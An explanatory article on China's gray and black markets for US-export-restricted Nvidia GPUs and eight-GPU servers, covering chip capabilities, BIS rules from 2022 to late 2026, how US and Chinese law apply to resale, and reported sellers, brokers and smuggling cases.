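# China's gray market for restricted Nvidia GPUs and servers

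## The chips, the servers and the rules that restrict them

China's gray market in Nvidia hardware is the trade inside China, outside the company's authorized channels, in genuine Nvidia processors and servers of a kind that US rules restrict. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that AI developers use to train and run their models. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, has required a license to ship the best of them to China.

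Many restricted chips reach China despite the rules. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI converts every chip to H100-equivalents by the number of 8-bit operations it performs per second, so one newer B200 counts as a little over two H100s. Once the hardware is in China, selling it there is not illegal.

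### What a datacenter GPU does

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Nvidia first made them to draw images in games. They suit AI because computing a neural network involves a very long series of matrix multiplications, each of which splits into many small, independent calculations. A datacenter GPU is designed for this work. It has no socket for a screen, runs day and night, and usually has far more memory than a gaming card, as well as faster memory.

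The memory matters because the model has to fit in it. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, take up one byte each at 8-bit precision, so a model with 70 billion parameters fills 70 gigabytes (GB). To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the GPU must read all 70 GB. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second for that user, however fast its arithmetic units are. The H200 has the same arithmetic units but reads 4,800 GB a second, which raises the limit to 69 tokens. Operators get around part of this limit by serving many users with each pass through the memory. Arithmetic speed then matters again, and it matters most in training.

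The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power but reads its memory faster, at 4,000 GB a second. It is therefore poor for training large models but rather good for running models that are already trained.

Links between chips matter when a model is too big for one GPU. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and needs 671 GB of memory at 8-bit precision. GPUs that share such a model exchange intermediate results many times for every token, and if the link is slow, their arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, moves 900 GB a second in and out of each H100, while an ordinary expansion slot in a current server moves about 128 GB a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090 and RTX Pro 6000 cards don't have NVLink and connect only through the slot.

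### The eight-GPU server

Nvidia mounts its datacenter GPUs in groups of eight on a single board, with switch chips that connect each GPU to all the others at full NVLink speed. Manufacturers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus add ordinary processors, network cards, cooling and power supplies to make a complete server. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, just too little for R1 at 8-bit precision, while eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which is more than enough. An eight-GPU server is therefore about the smallest machine that runs a very large model well, and companies that train models connect hundreds or thousands of these servers.

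The trade is also counted in servers because the fastest H100s, and the B200s and B300s in these machines, are bare modules that fit only Nvidia's board, so a buyer cannot install one in a desktop computer. Nvidia also sells the A100, H100 and H200 as plug-in cards, which can be sold one at a time, but a single B200 module is of little use without the rest of the server.

Reports sometimes call the eight-GPU server a "rack", but Nvidia also sells an actual rack with 72 GPUs from the same generation. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price for a B300 rack, which could be for 8 or 72 GPUs.

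The table lists the eight products that matter most to the trade. As of December 2026, exporting any of them to China requires a US license, though an exporter's chance of getting one varies a good deal.

| GPU | First shipped | Memory | Main use | US export status for China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | Training and running mid-sized models | Needs a license (since 2022) |
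| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | Training and running large models | Needs a license (since 2022) |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | As the H100, with more room for large models | Needs a license; case-by-case review since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| H20 | 2024 | 96 GB | Running finished models | Needs a license (since April 2025); Washington eased its stance in July 2025; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
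| B200 | 2024 | 180 to 192 GB | Training and running the largest models | Needs a license; BIS presumes denial |
| B300 | 2025 | Up to 288 GB | As the B200, with more memory | Needs a license; BIS presumes denial |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 32 GB | Gaming; running small models | Needs a license (above the 2023 performance limit) |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 2025 | 96 GB | Design and graphics work; running mid-sized models | Needs a license (above the 2023 performance limit) |

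### The US rules, 2022 to early 2026

BIS grades chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP. The A100's TPP is 4,992, and the B200's is about 36,000.

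The October 2022 rule applied only to chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB a second. The A100 was just above the first threshold and exactly at the second, while the H100 was well above both. Chinese companies could no longer order either chip, but they mainly lost the fast links, because Nvidia soon offered them the A800 and H800, which were close variants with slower links and needed no license.

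BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition about links. A TPP of 4,800 was then enough by itself to restrict a chip, and a further test, which divides TPP by the chip's area, covered some weaker products. The A800 and H800 became hard to get, as did a gaming card, the RTX 4090. The 4,800 limit also covers that card's successor, the RTX 5090, with a TPP of about 6,700, and the RTX Pro 6000, with about 8,000. Nvidia again designed products to avoid the restrictions, making slower gaming cards for China and the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which one of the new tests began.

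Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that, under the 2023 rules, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has also needed a license since November 2023 for chips that it receives in another country. BIS restated this in guidance on May 31, 2026, because exporters had become unsure whether the requirement still applied. The doubt arose from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The requirement covers both chips and finished computers, such as servers with eight GPUs, and Holland & Knight (2026) list the control class for each.

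In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on the H20 too. This hurt more than the chip's modest TPP would suggest, because the H20 was the main datacenter GPU that Nvidia could still sell in China. According to Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s since 2024, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Washington relented in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

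The rules for the H200 changed in a similar way. President Trump said late in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 and the older A100 and H100 qualify, but the B200 and B300 exceed both limits.

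According to the Federal Register (2026), a license under this policy requires the exporter to certify that the United States has enough of the product, that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from American customers, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the total TPP of the exports may not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States. Because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the H200, the chips must enter the United States before they go on to China, and they are subject to a 25 percent tariff on the way.

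Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Sales then picked up, and in the quarter that ended on October 25 Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20.

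The recovery was short. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, telling investors on November 17 that the company no longer ships these chips to China and has left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason. Washington had approved 10 Chinese buyers by then, but Beijing was restricting H200 imports. As of December 2026, the legal channel still formally exists, but Nvidia is not using it.

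### The remote access rule of November 2026

All of these rules concerned where a chip went and who received it, so none stopped a Chinese company from renting time on a GPU in, say, Malaysia and sending its work there over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) traces the legal basis for this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

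A rental business grew out of this opinion. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed International filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. Nvidia had begun to limit such rentals shortly before the government acted. Downing reported on November 9 that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51 percent non-Chinese quota.

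The new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, regulates exports of the hardware rather than the rental contract. An exporter now needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. The rule treats Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo in the same way. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. With B200s, it is about 42 servers. That is enough for a small research group but not for a company that trains large models.

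Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes provisions that make the threshold hard to avoid. Data centers that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among linked sites. The rule also applies to chips that left the United States for a permitted purpose if their owner later turns them over to Chinese customers. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That period has not ended as of December 2026, and some of the old rental capacity may well still be operating.

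The second part of the rule, which bears more directly on smuggling, now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion in these five countries. The rule also restored license requirements for a longer list of other destinations and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

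The rule makes it harder to rent on the scale that a leading Chinese AI developer needs, but renting below the threshold remains possible. Wiley interprets the rule as narrowing BIS's 2009 position without abandoning it. TechSpot's headline, which says that the rule closes the loophole, slightly overstates the change.

### How the hardware gets to China

Most of the restricted hardware in China probably gets there by diversion, which means moving a product from its declared buyer or destination to one barred from receiving it. Typically, a company in a third country buys the servers as if for its own use, and middlemen send them on to China. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of supplying $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to one such company.

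## What is legal and what is not, in China and under US law

A gray market is the sale of genuine goods by sellers the maker has not authorized, in a place where the sale itself is legal. This definition excludes counterfeit H100s and servers sold by official Nvidia partners. For the trade in China, the chip must also require a US license for export there at the time of the sale.

In a black market, either the goods or the sale is illegal where the deal happens. Heroin is itself illegal, while cigarettes are legal but become black-market goods when a dealer sells them untaxed.

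Parallel imports are genuine products that a trader buys lawfully in one country and brings into another without the maker's consent, usually because they cost less in the first country. An Australian shop might stock cameras from Japan this way. The trader can do this without breaking either country's law, and the buyer often loses only the warranty. Restricted GPUs in a Shenzhen shop look much like parallel imports, but someone usually broke US law to get them there.

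Reporters disagree on what to call the trade, sometimes within one publication. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, published by Tom's Hardware in mid-2026, calls it a black market. A few months later, on the same website, Ferreira (2026) used the phrase "gray market trading" in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Steve Burke, who investigated the trade for the American hardware reviewer GamersNexus, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in 2025 that it is a black market from the US perspective, but that the people he met in China see it as just the market. One of them, a trader named Vincent, did not know which cards Washington had banned. When Burke told him that the RTX 5090 was banned, Vincent objected that you could simply buy it.

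Both words can be right, because they refer to different laws. "Black" fits the unlawful export, and "gray" fits the later sale in China.

### How US law applies to a chip abroad

The US rules on chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. The EAR apply to products as well as people, so a chip can remain subject to them after it has left the United States and changed owners several times. *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, includes all US-origin goods "wherever located".

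TSMC makes Nvidia's datacenter chips mainly in Taiwan, so a rule based on US origin would miss many of them. BIS covers these with a foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan falls under the EAR if it is in a controlled class and either its makers used certain US technology or software, or the essential equipment in the plant is itself a product of such technology. The rule covers complete computers as well as bare chips, and as of April 2026 it applied regardless of destination.

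Whether a chip subject to the EAR needs a license depends on the type of chip, the destination, the user and the use. BIS regulates exports, which are shipments out of the United States "in any manner", including in a suitcase. It also regulates re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. If a Malaysian company sends restricted servers on to Shenzhen, it is re-exporting them and needs a US license, even if neither the company nor the servers have ever been in the United States. Routing the goods through a third country does not avoid the license requirement, because BIS treats goods in transit as going to their final destination.

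An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. When one company in Shenzhen sells an H100 to another, US law treats the sale as a transfer and may require a license. The term also covers goods that never leave China. Burke pointed out that Chinese factories assemble many RTX 5090s, and that outsiders can't easily tell what happens to faulty boards after they are thrown away. If a worker takes one home and sells it, the board has a new end user even though there was no new export.

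The broadest of these rules for people inside China is General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *Part 736*. Anyone who knows that an EAR violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with an item may not buy, sell, finance, store, use, lend, transport or "otherwise service" it, in whole or in part. License exceptions, which allow many ordinary exports without an individual license, do not override this prohibition. BIS's *Part 764* contains a similar ban that also covers negotiating such a deal.

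Suppose a smuggler brought an H100 to Shenzhen in 2024. The distributor who stores it, the broker who finds a buyer and the start-up that trains a model on it all break the US rule if they know how the chip arrived. A technician who repairs it with the same knowledge also breaks the rule, on an ordinary reading of its word "service". The rule sets no date after which the chip becomes legal to handle and makes no exception for a later owner who paid a fair price. It also applies regardless of nationality. BIS's *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, a provision about old shipments to Libya, restates the ban as applying to everyone, "including a non-U.S. Third Party".

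Whether a dealer violates the prohibition depends partly on what counts as knowledge. BIS tells companies to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods may be going to the wrong user or country. How suspicious a dealer should be depends on the product. BIS presumes it will deny license applications for the B300, so a dealer who understands the rules and sees one in Shenzhen has little reason to think it arrived lawfully. But an A100 could have arrived lawfully in 2021. Vincent, who had to ask which cards were banned, may have lacked the required knowledge, at least until Burke answered him.

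Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. In other countries, it usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years. The independent repair trade exists partly because of this restriction.

### What the United States can enforce in China

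A person who willfully violates US export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil fines and issue a denial order, which bars the named person from dealing in goods under the EAR, and the US government can confiscate seized goods. Obeying Chinese law is no defense, because Part 734 provides that a person who complies with foreign law must still comply with the EAR.

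These rules are hard to enforce against a shopkeeper in Shenzhen. US law authorizes BIS to investigate abroad and check where shipped goods ended up, but its own regulations require it to act with due care in a foreign jurisdiction and, as far as possible, follow the host country's laws. Its agents cannot raid a Chinese warehouse. They would need help from Chinese authorities, who do not regard the sale as an offense. A denial order would probably have little effect on a small trader who never bought from an American supplier, though it could badly hurt a large Chinese company with business abroad.

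Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, compared the trade with fentanyl dealing, which American police pursue because the drug is illegal where it is sold. GPU smugglers deliver to China, where the product is legal, so most of the difficulty is over once the goods leave the United States.

The legal risk falls mainly on people outside China or those who travel abroad. US prosecutors have brought several cases, and other governments have begun to do the same. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August over a scheme involving 130 B300 servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as its central figure.

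In November 2026 the Washington Post found restricted Nvidia chips on sale at Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's big electronics market. Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026) quotes the newspaper's description of the sales as "open defiance of U.S. export controls". That description is accurate under US law, but the sellers break no Chinese law merely by offering the chips.

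### What Chinese law allows

Reuters states that buying, selling and repairing Nvidia GPUs is not illegal in China. Schneider said the same about bringing them into the country, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) also says the market there is not illegal. These are journalists' summaries, which carry less weight than a statute or a court ruling, but there is good circumstantial evidence for them. BNN Bloomberg reports that tenders have shown the Chinese government and military buying the banned chips, which would be odd if buying them were a crime. One repair firm also shows off its premises in social media advertising.

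The repairers and traders who spoke to Reuters still withheld their names to avoid scrutiny from US or Chinese authorities. Vincent was more relaxed and told Burke, in effect, that his purchases were none of the Chinese government's business.

Importers can break Chinese law when they bring the goods into the country, because they must declare all imports and pay tax on them. China charges value-added tax of 13 percent on most imported goods, so someone who fails to declare a server that cost $400,000 abroad evades about $52,000. Article 153 of China's Criminal Law treats large-scale evasion of import taxes as smuggling, and Article 155 extends the offense to people who buy smuggled goods of substantial value directly from the smuggler. A dealer can therefore break the law by buying a smuggled server, even though dealing in servers is legal.

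Hong Kong has its own customs law. Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026) reports that on July 28 officers found about 225,000 undeclared chips in a car leaving for Shenzhen. The driver and his passenger face a charge of attempting to export unmanifested cargo, which carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of up to 2 million Hong Kong dollars (about $250,000). The chips averaged about $3.50 each in value, so they were certainly not datacenter GPUs, but the charge depends on the missing declaration and would also apply to undeclared H100s.

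### How China blocks chips that the United States allows

The Trump administration approved exports of the H200, but Chinese customs officers then received instructions to stop the chip at the border. Months later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware.

China relaxed the block slightly in the summer of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two companies each received roughly 10,000 chips in the first deliveries. Every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The US licenses allow each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but Beijing wants most of them to stay outside the mainland and has directed buyers to Hong Kong. *H200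 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) treats these approvals as China's own licensing system.

Beijing had not approved bulk imports of H200s by early November, and about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had come in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

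Beijing's motive seems to be mainly industrial. AsiaOne cites a July report that officials would let companies buy limited quantities of H200s for training but wanted the companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. Total approvals might be below 200,000, according to the report. Huawei is the obvious beneficiary, although in mid-2026 its newest chip was still in short supply and its software was well behind Nvidia's. Security is another stated concern. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has called some American graphics products a security risk and demanded answers about possible backdoors, according to GamersNexus.

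This pressure is strongest on companies like ByteDance and Tencent, which buy in bulk and need official approval to do so. It probably matters much less to a start-up that buys one server from a dealer in Shenzhen. As of December 2026, Beijing tightly controls official imports of H200s but appears to interfere little with the resale of Nvidia hardware inside the country.

### Five cases

The mildest case is an A100 that a Chinese company imported in 2021 and resells today. Nvidia had sold the chip for more than two years before the US ban, so it may have reached China without a violation, in which case General Prohibition Ten does not apply. The resale is legal in China. It counts as gray-market trade because the chip now needs a license and the seller is not an authorized dealer, though most people would call it a second-hand sale. US law may still restrict who can buy it. A sale to a military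 institute, for example, could be an in-country transfer that needs a license. Without the import papers, a buyer cannot easily tell this A100 from one that arrived after the ban.

US and Chinese law diverge most clearly on an H100 that reaches China through a third country. The United States restricted this chip before Nvidia launched it, so China has no stock of H100s from before the ban. Re-exporting one without a license breaks US law and may also break the third country's law. Malaysia, for example, requires its own permit for such re-exports. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports the seizure in June of 72 server units that shippers had falsely declared as "computer components". But once the H100 is in China, it can be sold there legally if the importer declares it properly and pays the tax. It is then a gray-market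 product in the full sense, and the US rule known as General Prohibition Ten covers every later owner who knows about the illegal re-export.

The legal status of an H200 depends on which approvals it had and where it went. One that Washington licensed and Beijing approved, like those ByteDance received, is an ordinary authorized import. One waiting in a Hong Kong warehouse is not on the mainland market. Chips that entered the mainland by indirect routes are harder to classify. If such a chip went to someone other than the buyer named on the US license, the sale probably violated the license terms. If it also entered without Beijing's approval, the importer may have broken Chinese rules as well, which would make the chip closer to a true black-market product than most smuggled H100s. That classification is uncertain, however, because the reports describe instructions to customs and individual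 approvals, and neither necessarily makes it an offense to own or resell an H200 already in the country.

Travelers who carry RTX 5090s to China in their luggage are doing the same trade on a small scale. Burke met a man in the United States who bought restricted gaming cards from private sellers on Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace and got them to China for a profit. Burke was "pretty sure" that this was illegal, and he was right under the EAR, because carrying a restricted card out of the country counts as an export and requires a license. In China, legality depends on whether the traveler declares the card. A card for resale is commercial cargo, however small, and a traveler who hides it from customs to evade tax also violates Chinese law. If the traveler then sells it directly, that sale is on the black market, but a shop that later buys the card in good faith and offers it for sale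 is operating in the gray market.

Burke found at least one accelerator at a Hong Kong university that appeared to be built from parts of defective units or spares, and GamersNexus describes repair shops that take working chips off dead boards and fit them with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. An A100 rebuilt this way still has Nvidia's central chip, which remains subject to the EAR on its new board. If the chip came to China lawfully in 2021, rebuilding the card is no more suspect under US law than reselling an intact A100 from that year. If a smuggler brought it in and the technician knows that, General Prohibition Ten applies. Under Chinese law, the dealer's description of the card probably matters most. Selling it as a rebuilt A100 is ordinary gray-market business, but passing it off as new and original is fraud.

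## Who sells: market stalls, brokers and server distributors

Sellers of restricted Nvidia hardware in China range from people with one graphics card to companies with several hundred servers. Shops and sole traders sell cards. Brokers own no hardware and earn a fee by matching buyers with sellers. Distributors buy servers in bulk and resell them to data centers or smaller sellers.

| Seller | Stock | Usual order | Customers | Main risk |
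|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, online seller or sole trader | A few cards, sometimes a few dozen | One card to a few dozen | Researchers, start-ups, app developers, gamers | Buying refurbished cards sold as new |
| Broker | None | One server to a few | Other brokers; companies that need servers | Weeks of unpaid work; legal trouble for a small fee |
| Distributor | Up to several hundred servers, in stock or on order | Dozens of servers or more | Data centers and their suppliers; smaller sellers | Large sums tied up in goods that officials may seize on the way |

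The groups overlap. A shopkeeper who takes an order for a card he does not have acts as a broker, and some shops also sell whole servers.

### From single cards to servers, 2023 to 2025

Eight months after the October 2022 rule, most of the visible trade was in single cards. Ye, Kirton and Lin interviewed ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China for the Reuters report *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). The vendors said they could easily get small numbers of A100s, but only one could get H100s. Two vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei market met the reporters in person, and most of the roughly 40 A100 sellers on one procurement website also had addresses there.

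The vendors sold small quantities because they had no regular supplier. They bought chips left over from Nvidia's big shipments to American companies, or imported a few through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Ivan Lau, co-founder of the Hong Kong start-up Pantheon Lab, wanted two to four new A100s, and the vendors he approached told him there would be no warranty or support. Vinci Chow, an economics lecturer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, had obtained four for his department. The research firm TrendForce estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000. Ye and colleagues could not estimate the total volume of the trade, and they relied mainly on what anonymous sellers told them, though Lau and Chow supported those accounts from the buyers' side.

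By the summer of 2024 supply was steadier. The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024) found more than 70 sellers advertising restricted chips online. The newspaper contacted 25 of them, checked purchases with Chinese buyers, and looked at transaction records, customs filings and photographs of the goods. Many of the verified sellers got dozens of high-end chips a month, and most took preorders for delivery in weeks. Some offered complete eight-GPU servers.

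Many of the sellers the Journal calls distributors were closer in scale to well-stocked shops. A merchant in Shenzhen, for example, received 20 GPUs from Singapore and 40 from an exporter in Taiwan in two March transactions. Customs filings confirm both shipments, but the merchant is the only source for the claim that the chips were A100s. Together, the 60 GPUs would fill seven servers.

The Wall Street Journal also interviewed a broker in Singapore known as "Brother Jiang". He took orders from AI companies, research institutions and resellers, and found the hardware through contacts at distributors and system integrators (companies that assemble and install computers) in Southeast Asia. He also helped arrange transport. One of his couriers was a student who carried six chips to China in his luggage and earned $100 for each. Jiang said he avoided big orders because they "would be too conspicuous".

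Other sellers were less cautious. One vendor told New York Times reporters that companies came to him for 200 or 300 chips at a time. Swanson and Fu's August 2024 investigation for the newspaper, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, drew on more than 85 interviews with officials, executives and analysts, as well as corporate records and visits to companies in Beijing, Kunshan and Shenzhen. It found dozens of suppliers in Shenzhen, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*.

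Another business owner said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, which is at least 250 servers at eight GPUs each. A seller who gets 50 chips a month, like some of those the Journal found, would need more than three years to handle as many. He showed photographs and a message to his supplier arranging an April delivery for $103 million. This evidence came from the seller himself and is weaker than a customs record, but the price of about $400,000 a server is believable for that year.

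The trade was mostly in chips from the Hopper generation or older until 2025, when sellers moved to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*, which summarizes another Wall Street Journal report, describes traders who used intermediaries in neighboring regions and promised complete Blackwell systems within six weeks.

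In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips had entered China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* explains that the finding was based on sales contracts, company documents and interviews with people who knew the deals directly. The sellers were registered companies in the provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui. According to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), several distributors began in May to sell B200s to suppliers of data centers that serve Chinese AI companies. The distributors therefore often sold to intermediaries, and the AI company that eventually used a server might never have dealt with them.

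Gate of the Era, a company in Anhui, was one of the biggest of these distributors. Tech.az, a technology site that summarized the findings, puts its sales at over $400 million. The servers cost roughly $420,000 to $560,000 each that spring and summer, so $400 million would buy about 700 to 950 of them. This is consistent with DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, which attributes several hundred systems to the company. If both sales totals are about right, Gate of the Era accounted for up to two-fifths of the sales that the Financial Times found.

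Gate of the Era was also very new. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site that reported on the investigation, says that the company was founded in February, amid rumors that Trump would ban H20 exports, and that a Shanghai company of the same name owns it. Tech.az gives the date as February 2024, but 2025 is much more likely, because Trump did not return to office until January 2025. The founders apparently expected the ban and set up the company to profit from it. Its contacts and capital must have come from elsewhere, since it could hardly have built up either in a few months.

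Contracts and filings are better evidence than a shopkeeper's claim about what he can get, because they list a buyer and a price, and the parties had little reason to invent them for a journalist. But a contract does not prove that the goods arrived, and the $1 billion is an estimate.

Small traders kept trading alongside these companies. When Steve Burke of GamersNexus set out to trace a restricted GPU from smuggler to user in 2025, his first contact was Chow, the economist Reuters had interviewed two years earlier. Chow would not name his suppliers. Burke told ChinaTalk that he found his two main sources, both middlemen, by messaging people who listed restricted GPUs on Alibaba. He told them he was making a video and would buy a card if necessary. Several were confused and asked whether he wanted to buy anything.

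Vincent, one of the traders Burke met, runs a trading company by himself and sells whatever makes money. He is a middleman between users like Chow and the people who bring cards from the United States. Burke and his colleagues spent three weeks in Hong Kong, Taiwan and several mainland cities, recorded more than 12 hours of interviews and, according to GamersNexus's entry for a journalism award, bought a GPU smuggled into China. They filmed people whom other reporters could only quote anonymously. The documentary is a good account of how small traders work, but because it features only one or two people at each step in the chain, it is little help in estimating how many there are.

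Some small lots also pass through formal tenders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, and were sold by companies without credentials as part of contracts worth several million dollars. These suppliers don't fit neatly into any of the three groups, because the GPUs were only one item in a larger sale.

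### Brokers with nothing to sell

In 2026 the price of a B300 server in Shenzhen rose so fast that people with no background in computing became brokers. *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), an October 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), mentions restaurant owners, gold dealers, Bitcoin miners and people who used to run beauty salons.

Zhou Zijie, one of the brokers in the article, had made his money in 2020 by reselling the filter fabric for face masks. In August 2026 he flew to Shenzhen to check claims that 1,000 B300 servers were in stock there. On his third day he heard that the owners of some B300s were staying at a hotel. He asked the 40 or 50 people waiting in the lobby and on the street who they were, and all of them were brokers. After two hours, three of the owners' employees turned up with beer and snacks and sat by the road. Zhou later had a few meals with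 them, but they never did business.

Owners tolerate brokers because brokers talk to strangers for them. Zhang Yilin, another broker, told Caijing that an owner cannot easily tell real customers from competitors and curious onlookers, and also worries that someone will report him. Each additional broker puts one more person between the owner and those strangers.

Each intermediary also makes it harder to agree on a deal. Zhou was looking for servers for a better-connected broker named Wang, who planned to resell them at a higher price. The closest Zhou got was a single B300 server in a warehouse near the Hong Kong border, which he could see only if he left his phone outside. The owner's representative hardly spoke, and gave his terms to a woman from a server company, who repeated them to Zhou. Anyone who bought this server also had to order eight more for later delivery. Zhou wanted only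 the one, and the owner refused to sell it alone.

Wang had agreed to pay Zhou 5,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, for each server. Sellers were quoting more than 15 million yuan for a B300 server in September, so Zhou's fee, worth about 33,500 yuan, would have been about 0.2 percent of the price. After almost two months, he had not completed any deals.

Wang then decided that he could find servers himself and told Zhou to look for buyers. Before discussing a sale, Wang demanded a business license and bank records as proof of funds. One supposed buyer sent a fake screenshot of large transactions. Another, who claimed to represent a local fire protection association, stopped replying when Zhou asked for documents. The genuine buyers, mostly big companies, had wasted time on false offers before. They refused to show a stranger their financial records and wanted to see the server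 first, so Zhou was stuck.

The buyers had reason to be cautious. *B300半年涨三倍*, an August 2026 news roundup on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), cites an insider who had come across at least three or four deals in which the seller's stock did not exist. The sellers had asked for proof of funds to collect information about the finances, purchases and computing plans of important Chinese companies, which meant they could benefit even if the buyer never paid a deposit.

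Li Ling, whose company modifies Nvidia chips and also buys servers for Chinese clients, told Caijing that most brokers have no chance. B300 servers that come in through what Li called regular channels are sold in lots of at least 128. The US is very unlikely to license the B300, so "regular" presumably means that the importer declares the servers to Chinese customs. One of Li's contracts in September specified a price of 10.3 million yuan per server. At that price, 128 servers would cost about 1.3 billion yuan, or nearly $200 million, which only a distributor or a very large buyer can pay.

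### From the warehouse to the data center

Many servers are stored in Hong Kong before they go to the mainland. On September 3, 2026, Zhang visited three warehouses there with an owner and a customer from Shenzhen. He counted at least four B300, eight H100 and more than ten H200 servers. The customer wanted four servers with AMD's MI350X, a chip that US rules also restrict, and planned to take two that day. Although the chips weren't Nvidia's, the deal is a useful example because Caijing followed most of its steps.

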